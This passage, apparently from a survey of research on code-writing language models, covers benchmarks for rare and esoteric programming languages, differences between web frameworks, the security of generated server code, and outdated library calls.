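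### Fine-tuning first, then reinforcement learning

In *Selective Left-Shift*, Samaraweera, Supun and Perera (2026) combined checked examples with the Agnostics verifier. They had Claude Code and GPT-OSS-120B write Julia programs and kept fewer than 1,000 that passed their tests. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 8B on these programs, then trained it further with reinforcement learning on about 500 problems.

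| Stage | MultiPL-E, Julia | Ag-LiveCodeBench-X, Julia |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.0 | 9 |
| After fine-tuning | 57.9 | 18.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 68.6 | 39.2 |
| Agnostics, same original model | 61 | 25 |

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning seem to have taught the model different things. On MultiPL-E, fine-tuning cut the share of programs with syntax or compilation errors from 45.9% to 0.6%, but the share with wrong output rose from 2.5% to 27.7%. Because the model could write valid Julia after fine-tuning, reinforcement learning had many more working programs to compare.

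The choice of problems also mattered. The researchers picked problems slightly harder than those the fine-tuned model could reliably solve. When they used 500 problems of random difficulty instead, the final score was 52.2%, below the 57.9% from fine-tuning alone.

They also gave partial credit for each test passed, but discarded any group without a fully correct program. This prevents training from reinforcing fixed-string programs when a group contains nothing else. It also means that partial credit cannot help when every attempt in a group fails, which was the original reason for using it. The initial fine-tuning has to solve that problem instead.

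The lead over Agnostics is clearer on the harder benchmark than on MultiPL-E, where the paper reports 68.6% for the final model in its main table but 63.5% in its error analysis. The lower figure is only slightly above Agnostics' 61%. The examples came from much stronger models, so part of the gain may reflect those models' knowledge of Julia. The researchers estimate the total cost at $54, compared with about $320 for an Agnostics run.

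### What input and output tests leave out

All these tests use short programs or single functions. Contest problems rarely need the statistical packages that draw many people to R, or the kind of large numerical programs scientists write in Fortran. The Agnostics verifier could in principle run programs that use files or a network, but the researchers did not train on such tasks. Problems with several correct answers would also need a more complex check than comparing text.

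Skill with single functions does not always extend to code that builds on other code. Cassano and colleagues wrote 14 problems that require user-defined types, helper functions or outside libraries. Fine-tuning raised StarCoderBase-15B's score on these problems from 28.4% to 41.3% in Racket but lowered it from 50.6% to 42.9% in OCaml. The OCaml drop amounts to about one of the 14 problems, but it could mean that fine-tuning had fitted the model too closely to isolated functions.

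Input and output tests also don't measure style. A Julia program written like Python earns the full reward if it prints the right answer. Cassano and colleagues had two experienced Racket teachers grade programs for 35 problems without knowing which model had written them. The average style score fell from 89.5% before fine-tuning to 85.2% after. The fine-tuned model used more nested conditions and more loops where Racket programmers would use recursion, as one might expect from training on translated Python. No comparable grading exists for the Agnostics models. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for style and maintainability in Haskell, OCaml and Scala, which could be used to test the Agnostics OCaml model.

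Agnostics also needs a compiler or interpreter that runs from the command line, and a model that already writes an occasional correct program in the language.

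## Languages almost absent from the training data

Qwen 3 4B could learn Fortran through reinforcement learning because it occasionally wrote a correct program. Some languages have so little public code that a model may never write a correct program in them. Many are private, because companies often have their own programming languages and configuration formats and don't publish the code written in them. Researchers without access to that code use rare public languages instead.

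Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, tested six coding agents in four esoteric languages, which people invented as puzzles or jokes and hardly anyone uses for practical work. The problems come from an earlier benchmark, *EsoLang-Bench*, in which Sharma and Chopra (2026) also counted the GitHub projects tagged with each language's name.

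| Language | What a program looks like | Tagged projects |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | A string of one-character commands that change numbers on a tape | 2,028 |
| Whitespace | Spaces, tabs and line breaks that encode instructions | 125 |
| Befunge-98 | A grid of one-character commands, with arrows that redirect execution | 86 |
| Shakespeare | A play whose characters store numbers and change them by talking | 11 |

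Python has about 685,000.

### A language with eight commands

Brainfuck's tape is a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and a pointer marks the current cell. The language has no variables or functions, only these commands:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `>` and `<` | Move the pointer one cell right or left |
| `+` and `-` | Add 1 to the current cell or subtract 1 from it |
| `,` and `.` | Read one character into the cell or print the cell as a character |
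| `[` and `]` | Repeat the commands in between until the current cell is 0 |

The Brainfuck program `,>,[<+>-]<.` adds the values of two cells. It reads one character into each cell, then repeatedly subtracts 1 from the right cell and adds 1 to the left until the right cell reaches 0, and finally prints the left cell as a character. Given the input 57, it prints the letter "l" instead of 12, because computers store the characters 5 and 7 as the codes 53 and 55, which add up to 108, the code for "l".

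To print 12, a program must convert both characters to numbers, add them, split the sum into two digits and convert each digit back to a character. The benchmark's version of this task also includes negative numbers and sums such as 999 + 1, which don't fit in one cell.

Brainfuck can stand in for a company's private language because it has precise rules and a working interpreter but few public examples. It is probably harder to write, though, because companies usually want their languages to be readable. But it has been public since 1993, so training data probably contains more of it than of a language used only inside one company.

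### One answer without tools

Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 problems, 20 at each of four difficulty levels. The problems range from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. Models had to solve the same problems in each of the four languages and in a fifth, Unlambda. The prompt included documentation and examples. One of the researchers had used these and an interpreter to solve most of the problems.

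Four of the five models also attempted the problems in Python and JavaScript, and all four solved at least 98.8% in each. In the esoteric languages, the best result was 9 of 80 problems (11.2%), in Befunge-98, and no model solved any problem above the easiest level. Adding three solved problems to the prompt raised the average score by 0.8 points. The best results came from giving the model the interpreter's output and letting it revise its program up to five times. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) had similarly found that models wrote some correct programs in four other esoteric languages from documentation and a few examples, but did far worse than in common languages.

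It is unclear which model scored best. The first version of the *EsoLang-Bench* paper, from March 2026, reports that GPT-5.2 solved 9 problems in Befunge-98 and 5 in Brainfuck. The revised version reports the same counts for GPT-5.4. The two models may have tied, but because the counts are identical, they are a poor baseline for GPT-5.4.

No model solved any problem in Whitespace. Models typically added visible text to their answers, such as an introductory sentence, even when told to write only spaces, tabs and line breaks. The paper attributes the failure to the scarcity of Whitespace code in training data and the lack of any commercial reason to train models on it.

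### Six agents with an interpreter

For the later study, Sharma and colleagues left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. They ran each agent through all 80 problems of a language in a fixed order. The agent had a short reference card for the language and could run its programs without limit. It could submit up to three programs per problem, and a problem counted as solved only if one of them passed all six hidden tests. The agent couldn't return to earlier problems, but it kept its files and could reuse code.

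The table gives the percentage of problems solved in each language and, for comparison, each model's published score on SWE-bench Verified, the set of Python bug fixes.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean of the four | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (highest reasoning setting) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 79.6 |
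| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 | 73.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 | 73.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 | 76.8 |

The six agents' scores span 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified but 88.4 points in the esoteric languages. Chance explains little of this difference, because the number of problems solved never varied by more than two across three sessions with the same agent and language. Kimi K2.5's last place is less certain, because the paper's settings list the model tested as Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier release. The two scores in that row may therefore belong to different models.

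In March, the highest score for any agent in any of these languages was 13.8%, in Brainfuck, according to the *EsoLang-Bench* project page. By June, GPT-5.4 had solved 98.8% of the same problems. The agents in the two studies differed in their models and working conditions, so better models alone do not explain the rise.

The amount of public code does not predict which languages were hard for the agents. Their average score was lowest in Brainfuck, at 35%, even though it has the most public code of the four languages, and highest in Whitespace, at 84%. Whitespace has built-in instructions for arithmetic and for reading and printing whole numbers, so an agent mainly needs a script that turns named instructions into spaces and tabs. Opus 4.6 wrote such a script, 84 lines long, before attempting its first Whitespace problem. The earlier scores of zero were therefore probably due more to the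 difficulty of writing invisible characters directly than to difficulty understanding the language.

### Programs that write programs

The strongest agents used a similar method in Brainfuck and Befunge-98. They wrote a Python program, called a generator, that output the program in the target language. The paper calls this metaprogramming, and the agents' instructions did not suggest it.

In one session, Opus 4.6's first attempt at adding two integers in Brainfuck was 1,884 characters long and failed. The model then wrote a Python generator that produced 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed all the tests. One appendix describes the failed version as handwritten, while another, which seems to cover the same session, attributes it to a simpler generator. In both accounts, a better generator solved the problem.

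The generator handles the bookkeeping that makes Brainfuck so error-prone by naming cells and tracking the pointer's position. If the pointer is on cell 3 and the next step needs cell 7, the generator writes `>>>>`. To empty a cell, it writes `[-]`, which subtracts 1 until the cell reaches 0. The agent combines these pieces into larger operations, such as digit-by-digit addition with carrying. It can then describe each new problem in terms of these operations and let the generator write the Brainfuck.

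Later problems become easier as the collection of operations grows. In a session with looser rules, Opus 4.6 needed the least common multiple of two numbers and already had code to compute their greatest common divisor (GCD). It planned to divide one number by the GCD before multiplying by the other, which keeps the intermediate results small.

To find out how much the generators mattered, the researchers forbade them. They also tested generators in languages other than Python. These are the numbers of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80:

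| Method | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator in Python | 64 | 79 |
| Generator in JavaScript | 63 | 77 |
| Generator in Rust | 55 | 79 |
| No generator | 27 | 29 |

The gain therefore comes from working in a familiar language, which need not be Python. Scores in Befunge-98 also fell sharply without generators.

The experiment probably overstates the effect somewhat. The researchers enforced the ban by taking away the agents' command line, which agents can also use for other things, such as running scripts that test a program on many inputs. In an online summary, Sharma and colleagues say the ban barely affected Whitespace and Shakespeare because the agents did not need generators there. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Opus 4.6's 84-line script for Whitespace.

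Even without generators, both agents solved more than 20 Brainfuck problems, so they must have solved some above the easiest level, which has only 20. The models in the original benchmark solved none above that level, so practice with an interpreter seems to help agents write Brainfuck directly too.

### Working code helped more than advice

Weaker agents might have failed because they never thought of writing a generator, or because they could not write a good one. To separate these explanations, the researchers gave three agents written advice based mainly on Opus 4.6's sessions. The advice was to treat Python as a compiler, store numbers as separate decimal digits, test unusual inputs, and correct the generator instead of its output. In another condition, the agents also received a small code library.

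| Agent | Language | No help | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice alone made almost no difference. Agents usually tried to follow it, but their generators produced faulty code, or they went back to patching the output by hand. With the library, Sonnet 4.6 solved as many Brainfuck problems as Opus 4.6 had without help. Haiku 4.5 could not use even the finished code.

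Written rules had worked better in Guo and colleagues' bug-fixing experiments, perhaps because the rules described habits the models could already carry out, such as reproducing a failure before editing. A Brainfuck generator needs correct code for arithmetic and printing to be useful.

The Brainfuck library contained no solutions to the problems, but the strong agents had developed its operations while working on the same 80 problems, so it may be less useful for a different set. GPT-5.4 mini solved 15 problems with advice and 64 with the Befunge-98 library. This improvement is more puzzling, because the library was a simulator for running programs and the agents already had an interpreter. Being able to run and inspect programs from its own Python scripts may have helped the model.

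More test runs did not make up for a poor method. When the researchers allowed more interpreter runs, from three per problem up to an unlimited number, Opus 4.6 improved in both languages, Sonnet 4.6 improved only in Befunge-98, and Haiku 4.5 stayed near zero. Opus 4.6 did not do better by writing more, since it solved the 20 easiest Befunge-98 problems with about half as many tokens as Sonnet 4.6.

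These results suggest that a company with a private language could have a strong model build and test a library once, then give the library to a cheaper model, provided that model is good enough to use it.

### New languages of an ordinary kind

Brainfuck is both rare and awkward to program in. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) studied rarity with less of the awkwardness by choosing Gleam and MoonBit, two recent languages that resemble established ones. In July 2025, GitHub had about 2,900 projects in Gleam and 400 in MoonBit, compared with 22,200 in Racket and 21.5 million in Python. The paper calls Gleam and MoonBit no-resource languages, meaning that models have seen virtually no code in them.

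GPT-4o, o3-mini and two Qwen models attempted, without tools, 227 hard problems translated into nine programming languages. They solved 59% to 89% of the problems in Python and Java, and 27% to 84% in five low-resource languages. In Gleam and MoonBit, they solved about 1% at most.

The models did better on easy problems, where knowledge of other languages is sometimes enough. In one, the model is given the first line of a function and has to complete it to compute the volume of a cube. The answer, `return l * l * l;`, is the same in MoonBit as in Java. On harder problems, the models mostly failed on syntax. About two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures in the two new languages were syntax errors, as were up to 90% of o3-mini's in Gleam. In the established languages other than Java, the share was typically below 10%.

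The study then compared several ways of teaching a model the new languages. These are the pass@1 scores of Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B on the hard problems, in percent:

| Method | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Five similar code examples in the prompt | 1.3 | 5.8 |
| Relevant documentation in the prompt | 0.9 | 7.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on functions with descriptions | 3.0 | 10.9 |
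| Further pretraining | 12.5 | 25.9 |
| Further pretraining and instruction transfer | 26.1 | 32.6 |

Further pretraining probably did better than fine-tuning because it could use more of the scarce data. Fine-tuning needs functions with descriptions, and those available came to 3.6 million tokens in Gleam and 0.5 million in MoonBit. Pretraining can use whole files and documentation, which came to 28.3 million tokens for Gleam and 13.7 million for MoonBit.

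However, further pretraining can damage a model's ability to follow instructions. The researchers therefore applied it to the base model, the version from before instruction training, and added that ability afterwards. Their method, instruction transfer, treats the effect of instruction training as a difference between parameters:

new model = further-pretrained base + (instruction-trained model − original base)

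Suppose a parameter is 0.50 in the original base model, 0.47 after instruction training and 0.56 after further pretraining on Gleam. The new model's value is 0.56 + (0.47 − 0.50) = 0.53. The same calculation applies to every parameter and takes almost no compute. It requires a published base model and an instruction-trained version of it.

The model's final MoonBit score of 32.6% is close to its scores in Racket (33.0%) and Haskell (31.6%) without extra training, but far below its 70.6% in Python. A few thousand files were enough to bring a language it barely knew up to the level of its weaker low-resource languages, and the model could then go on to reinforcement learning.

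Giagnorio and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 and did not let them run the code they wrote. Syntax errors were the main cause of failure, and a compiler reports these, so an agent could probably correct many of them. The near-zero scores therefore don't show that the agents of 2026 would fail in Gleam. Training may still be worthwhile for code completion, which has to be quick, or for companies that want to run their own smaller model.

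### Where translation works and where it fails

GPT-5.4 solved almost all of the Brainfuck problems with a generator, but only 29 of 80 without one. It could therefore produce working programs in an unfamiliar language, but could not write that language as well as Python. The difference does not matter to a user who needs only the output, and ordinary compilers also translate readable code into instructions that hardly anyone writes by hand.

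The agent's success depends partly on its tools, and much of that success would disappear without an interpreter. A company's language may run only on special equipment or on a customer's system, or each run may be slow or change real data. In these cases the agent could still write a generator, but it could not check its assumptions about the language. One wrong assumption in a shared operation would cause errors in every program that used it.

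Translation also works best when the target language is small. Everything in Brainfuck is built from eight commands, so an agent can test each building block and rely on it. In a large language with its own libraries, much of the work is knowing which function to call, and a Python generator doesn't supply that knowledge.

The generated code is also hard to maintain, since nobody could comfortably edit 24,500 characters of Brainfuck that add two numbers. A company could have people edit the Python generator instead and regenerate the target code after each change. But if colleagues also edited the target code directly, the next run would overwrite their work. They would also need to understand the generator, which may be harder to read than a short program in the company's own language.

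All the problems in both studies require writing new, self-contained code. Most work in a company's private language would involve existing programs, which an agent must read before it can change them safely. A generator doesn't help an agent read code, only write it, and neither study tested whether an agent could fix a bug in someone else's Brainfuck or Gleam program.

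## The same application in different web frameworks

A model can write good code in a programming language and still write faulty code for one of that language's frameworks. A framework supplies ready-made functions, as a library does, and also determines how the rest of the program must be organised. React, Vue and Angular all build on JavaScript, and a programmer can make the same web page with any of them, but code written for one doesn't work in another.

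### One button in three forms

Take a button that counts how often a visitor has clicked it. In plain HTML and JavaScript, it needs a single file that a browser can open directly:

```html
<button id="counter">Clicked 0 times</button>
<script>
  const button = document.getElementById('counter');
  let count = 0;
  button.addEventListener('click', () => {
    count += 1;
    button.textContent = `Clicked ${count} times`;
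  });
</script>
```

The program finds the button on the page and rewrites its text after every click. In React, the programmer instead describes how the button should look for any given count:

```jsx
import { useState } from 'react';

export default function Counter() {
  const [count, setCount] = useState(0);
  return (
    <button onClick={() => setCount(count + 1)}>
      Clicked {count} times
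    </button>
  );
}
```

React redraws the button whenever the program calls `setCount`. The HTML-like tags inside the function are not valid JavaScript, so a build tool has to translate the file before a browser can run it. The Angular version is different again:

```ts
import { Component } from '@angular/core';

@Component({
  selector: 'app-counter',
  template: `<button (click)="increment()">
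    Clicked {{ count }} times
  </button>`
})
export class CounterComponent {
  count = 0;
  increment() { this.count += 1; }
}
```

In Angular, a component is a TypeScript class, and its page template has its own syntax. If a model writes Angular's `(click)` in a React component, the code will not build, even if its click-counting logic is correct.

Frameworks also have rules about where files go and about a component's life cycle, which covers when the framework creates, redraws and removes it. To load data when a component first appears, programmers normally use `useEffect` in React and `ngOnInit` in Angular. A Vue component usually has its template, script and styling in separate blocks of one file.

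### Early results

Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Bench*, gave models 50 web projects, each with 20 tasks that build on one another. A project takes a senior engineer four to eight hours. Four of the projects are the same blog site in four frameworks. These are GPT-4o's scores on them, with each framework's popularity on GitHub in March 2025:

| Framework | GitHub stars | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
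| React | 229,000 | 35% |
| Vue | 208,000 | 30% |
| Angular | 96,000 | 5% |
| Svelte | 79,000 | 20% |

A run ends when the model gets stuck, so 35% means that GPT-4o completed seven tasks, and 5% means that it completed one. This way of scoring magnifies small differences. If a model passes each task with probability p, the average number it completes is

p + p² + p³ + … + p²⁰

This comes to 7.9 tasks (40%) with p = 0.9 and 4.0 tasks (20%) with p = 0.8. The gap between React and Svelte could therefore reflect a modest difference in skill. The Angular score is harder to attribute to bad luck, because Xu and colleagues report the best of five runs, but one persistent obstacle, such as a repeated setup error, would be enough to produce it.

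Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DesignBench*, found a similar weakness in Angular with more models and pages. They showed nine models screenshots of web pages and asked for code that would reproduce them. These are the percentages of programs that compiled, for five of the models:

| Model | React | Vue | Angular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.4 | 97.5 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.2 | 94.9 | 71.1 |
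| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.8 | 83.9 | 71.1 |
| Pixtral-124B | 97.2 | 97.5 | 75.9 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 89.9 | 49.2 | 69.9 |

Each column covers different pages because the researchers collected sites that already used that column's framework. They therefore also had the models rebuild pages in frameworks other than the original. Angular programs still compiled only 60% to 70% of the time on average, so the choice of pages doesn't explain the result.

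Code from Llama-3.2-11B, a small model, compiled as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in Angular, but its compilation rate in Vue was 48 points lower. The Angular result seems more likely to come from a mistake common to nearly all the models, or from something in the prompt or test setup, than from Angular's difficulty, which should have favored the stronger model.

The models also had less trouble with Angular when they started from existing code. Angular code from the four larger models in the table compiled 91% to 100% of the time when they edited an existing page, and 93% to 100% when they repaired one. An existing file shows the model which form Angular requires. Editing also takes fewer new lines than writing a whole page, so there are fewer chances to make a mistake.

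### Newer models on identical tasks

*WebCompass* (Lei, Che and colleagues, 2026) compared four models from late 2025 on 180 tasks. Each model did every task in plain HTML, CSS and JavaScript, in React, and in Vue. A third of the tasks were to build a new site, a third were to add a feature such as a shopping cart to an existing site, and a third were to fix a defect such as overlapping text or a button that didn't work.

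Tests can't measure how a page looks, so the researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 as a judge. For new sites, it worked as an agent that clicked through the pages in a real browser and wrote its own checks. Its scores correlated closely with human scores (0.93 to 0.96). It was also one of the four models being compared and may have favoured its own output, but that would distort the comparison between models more than the comparison between frameworks.

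Each task has three scores out of 100, which broadly cover whether the code works technically, whether its features behave correctly and how the page looks. The table gives their averages for new sites and for edits:

| Task | Model | Plain code | React | Vue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New site | GPT-5.2 | 63.9 | 56.8 | 55.7 |
| New site | Gemini 3 Pro | 65.1 | 51.5 | 62.2 |
| New site | Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 66.2 |
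| New site | Qwen3-VL-235B | 49.0 | 35.9 | 30.9 |
| Edit | GPT-5.2 | 61.0 | 39.9 | 42.5 |
| Edit | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 49.5 | 39.0 |
| Edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.1 | 49.1 | 36.2 |
| Edit | Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.5 | 18.2 | 14.8 |

Plain code came first in every row. Lei and colleagues attribute this to the amount of new code in these tasks, since each added line could break a framework's rules. The typical edit changed between 646 and 1,976 lines, depending on the model, while the typical repair changed fewer than 20.

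Claude Opus 4.5 lost only 2 points when it built a new site in React, but 23 when it edited an existing one. Its main difficulty with React was evidently changing existing code, perhaps because an edit has to fit components that the model didn't write.

On repairs, the order changed for one model, GPT-5.2, which averaged 66.5 in React, 61.6 in Vue and 61.4 in plain code. Most of its advantage in React came from finding the cause of the defect, where it scored 54.6, compared with 44.1 in plain code. Lei and colleagues suggest that React's division into components helps a model isolate the fault. If so, the other models should have benefited too, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher in plain code than in React (65.7 against 62.3), as did Qwen3-VL (47.8 against 44.7). Gemini 3 Pro's repairs also kept more of the page's interactions working in plain code than in React (86.6 against 81.7). The reversal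 could be peculiar to GPT-5.2, or partly due to chance, since each group had 60 tasks.

### Familiarity or inherent difficulty

Lei and colleagues conclude that the differences come mainly from the frameworks themselves. They argue that the cause can't be specific to one model, because Qwen3-VL, an open model, has the same strengths and weaknesses as the three closed models, though it performs at a lower level. They also suggest that Vue's scores are low because a model has to keep three kinds of syntax consistent within one file.

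The problem with this argument is that the models' developers all draw training data from the same public web. If it contains far more React code than Vue code, every model will be weaker in Vue, however simple Vue is. Later training can add to the imbalance. For example, *FullStack-Agent* (2026) used only two frameworks in its main experiments, Next.js (which builds on React) for the visible pages and NestJS for the server.

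The four models' results are also too different to support the argument. On edits, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 13 points higher in React than in Vue, whereas GPT-5.2 scored 3 points lower. On new sites, Gemini 3 Pro scored 11 points lower in React than in Vue. Any difference in difficulty between the frameworks was the same for all the models, so these contrasts must come from the models or from chance.

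In 2025, models did much worse in Angular than in Vue, although the two frameworks are about equally popular. Xiao and colleagues cite usage figures of 39.5% for React, 17.1% for Angular and 15.4% for Vue. Familiarity could still explain the gap, because usage is a poor measure of training data. Companies often use Angular for large internal systems whose code never becomes public, and much of the older public code follows conventions that Angular has since changed.

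Some of the difference between frameworks is almost certainly inherent. A browser still displays a plain HTML page that has a stray closing tag, while Angular's compiler rejects a template with the same mistake. How much of the gap this explains is unknown.

To test whether unequal training data explains the performance gap between React and Vue, researchers could write the same applications in both frameworks, train copies of one model on equal, increasing amounts of code from each, and see whether the gap closes. The weakness of this experiment is that the model would already have seen more React in pretraining.

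Disguising the frameworks would largely avoid that problem. The researchers would rename the functions and change the special syntax in both, give the model equally detailed documentation for each, and translate its answers back before testing them. Suppose a model scores 60 in React and 50 in Vue. If it scores 40 in both disguised versions, familiarity explains the original gap. If it scores 45 in disguised React and 35 in disguised Vue, the ten-point gap comes from the frameworks' design. A model might still recognise the disguised React, so the result would set a lower limit on the effect of familiarity.

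*ADK Arena* (2026) applies a related design to toolkits for building AI agents. Two models wrote agents with 51 toolkits, and some tests removed sources of information to see how much the models depended on them. The cost per agent ranged from about $0.60 to $3.40. The paper treats cost as a sign of how complex a toolkit is, but the cost would presumably also be higher for toolkits the model had rarely seen.

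### Server code and security

Frameworks also organise the server side of an application, which stores data and answers requests from the browser. Mistakes there can expose users' data. *BaxBench* (2025) tests for such mistakes with 392 tasks, which pair each of 28 small applications with each of 14 frameworks across six programming languages.

The model receives an exact description of the requests that the program must answer. The tests send those requests over the network, so they work for any language or framework, much like the input and output tests for contest problems. Other programs then attack the server, for instance by requesting a file outside the folder that users are allowed to see. A program counts as secure if every attack fails. The security score is therefore an upper limit, since an attack that nobody tried might still succeed.

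According to *BaxBench*, models wrote fewer correct programs in less popular frameworks, and the attacks succeeded against a larger share of the correct ones. That share is based on different applications in each framework. If models complete only the simpler applications in a rare framework, and simple applications are easier to secure, the share understates how vulnerable their code is in that framework.

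Results for individual weaknesses are mixed. Programs in Actix, a Rust framework, did worse on several of them. Programs in Ruby on Rails and the PHP framework Lumen did better against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script that runs in other visitors' browsers. Rails blocks the usual form of this attack by default when it inserts text into a page, so the program is protected even if the model adds no defence of its own. This protection comes from the framework's design and has nothing to do with the model's familiarity with it. The effect of popularity is harder to isolate because many of the less popular frameworks also use a different programming language.

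Later results show progress in correctness but less in security. von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBaxBuilder*, tested newer models on the original applications and on 40 new ones, all in the same 14 frameworks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest scores:

| Applications | Correct | Correct and secure | Correct but exploitable, as a share of correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 28 | 81% | 60% | 26% |
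| New 40 | 83% | 36% | 57% |

GPT-5 directed the writing of the new attacks, which are more thorough than the human-written ones. The lower security score on the new applications therefore doesn't mean that the model had memorised the original ones. When von Arx and colleagues used the same method to write attacks for the original applications, those attacks flagged more than twice as many programs as the human-written attacks had. Running the models as agents raised the scores slightly but left a large gap between correctness and security.

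Those figures combine all 14 frameworks. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (October 2026) reports separate results for two Python frameworks. Without any reminder about security, an agent wrote 23 correct programs out of 28 in FastAPI, and 16 of them withstood the attacks. In Flask it wrote 24 correct programs, and 18 withstood the attacks. The difference is negligible, but both frameworks are widely used, so the result is weak evidence about rare ones. The makers of some frameworks have begun to run their own tests. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) added four models to the Rails project's benchmark in August, a week after its launch. Because that benchmark covers only Rails, it can be used to compare models but not to determine whether Rails is harder for them than other frameworks.

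The training tasks in *SecPI* (2026) could be used to test the effect of familiarity directly. *SecPI* found that reasoning models did very poorly on *BaxBench* and suspected that the unusual task format was the cause. Before teaching the models about security, the researchers therefore trained them on 484 other server applications. Each was specified for all 14 frameworks, making 6,776 tasks, so the models got equal practice in every framework on the same applications. If such training raised scores much more in the rare frameworks than in the popular ones, lack of exposure would be the more likely explanation for the rare frameworks' low scores.

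## Libraries that change after training

The libraries a project uses can change over time. Their developers rename functions, drop parameters and remove features, but a model's weights stay fixed after training.

In the shop example from the first section, the model has to add a grand total as the last row of a pandas table. An older model writes:

```python
totals = totals.append(grand_total, ignore_index=True)
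```

In pandas 1.5 this works, with a warning. pandas 2.0, released in April 2023, no longer has the method, and the program stops with `AttributeError: 'DataFrame' object has no attribute 'append'`. The replacement is:

```python
totals = pd.concat([totals, pd.DataFrame([grand_total])], ignore_index=True)
```

Code that uses an outdated library call often keeps working for a while. *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries* (He and Xiao, 2026) traced 830 outdated functions, methods and classes in 33 libraries, including 124 in pandas. In 68.6% of cases, the old call still ran after the library announced its replacement. During that time, programmers can keep publishing code in the old style, and the old calls raise no error when a model copies them.

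### Unseen versions and mixed versions

The `append` mistake can have two causes. A model trained before pandas 2.0 came out has no information about the change unless someone supplies it. A model trained later probably had both forms in its training data and may use the one that doesn't fit the installed version. More recent training data fixes the first problem but may not fix the second.

*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tests mainly for the second problem. Its 328 coding tasks cover documented changes in 26 Python libraries, using versions from 2014 to 2023 that most of the tested models could have seen in training. Each prompt names the library version, and the tests run with that version installed. One task asks for a violin plot in Seaborn 0.13.0. GPT-4o mini set the plot's smoothing with the older parameter `bw`, which Seaborn had replaced with `bw_method` and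 `bw_adjust`.

The scores date from July 2025. OpenAI's o1 scored highest on a single attempt, at 51.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 50.0%. GPT-4.1 rose from 48.5% to 58.5% when the prompt included relevant documentation. However, the benchmark has no comparison group of similar problems about functions that never changed, so it's unclear how many failures are due to library versions.

### Layers of version knowledge

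Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) included such a group in *LibEvoBench*. They tracked PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy through 29 versions and called a function stable if its name and parameters never changed, and evolving otherwise. They report over 125,000 test items and 16,000 functions, but their tables add up to 124,426 items, and the 16,000 counts a function once for each task it appears in. The three libraries have 11,386 distinct public functions, classes and similar elements.

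There are three tasks:

| Task | What the model receives | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Calling | Code from a real project with one call missing | The call |
| Identification | A description with the function's name removed | The name |
| Signature recall | A function's name and a library version | All its parameters in that version |

The models had no tools and, in the main tests, answered without reasoning first. GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3% on stable functions and 86.1% on evolving ones. The open model Qwen3.5-397B averaged 80.2% and 68.9%.

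Scores on stable functions were about the same in every version, while scores on evolving functions fell towards the newest. This table gives the gap between the two groups in PyTorch, in percentage points:

| Model | Oldest version | Newest version | Newest version, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.5 | 24.8 | 21.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.5 | 20.2 | 17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6 | 11.5 | 10.9 |

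Unseen versions explain only part of this. The training data of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 extends past the release of every version tested, and their gaps still grew. For models whose data ends somewhere within the range, scores on evolving functions fell by 4.8 points before that date and by another 8.3 after it. Cipollone and colleagues suggest that performance depends on how much code using each version had accumulated by the time of training, which would mean that models know more about old versions than recent ones.

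The comparison with stable functions doesn't fully prove that explanation. A stable function has existed since the oldest version tested, so it has had years to appear in tutorials and public code. Many evolving functions are recent additions. The models may do badly on them because the functions are new and little used, rather than because the models confuse versions.

Testing how well models recall function signatures gives more direct evidence of confusion. Of the parameters that GPT-5.1 listed for PyTorch functions whose parameters had changed, 12.2% belonged to a different version and 26.3% had never existed. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 6.3% and 6.5%.

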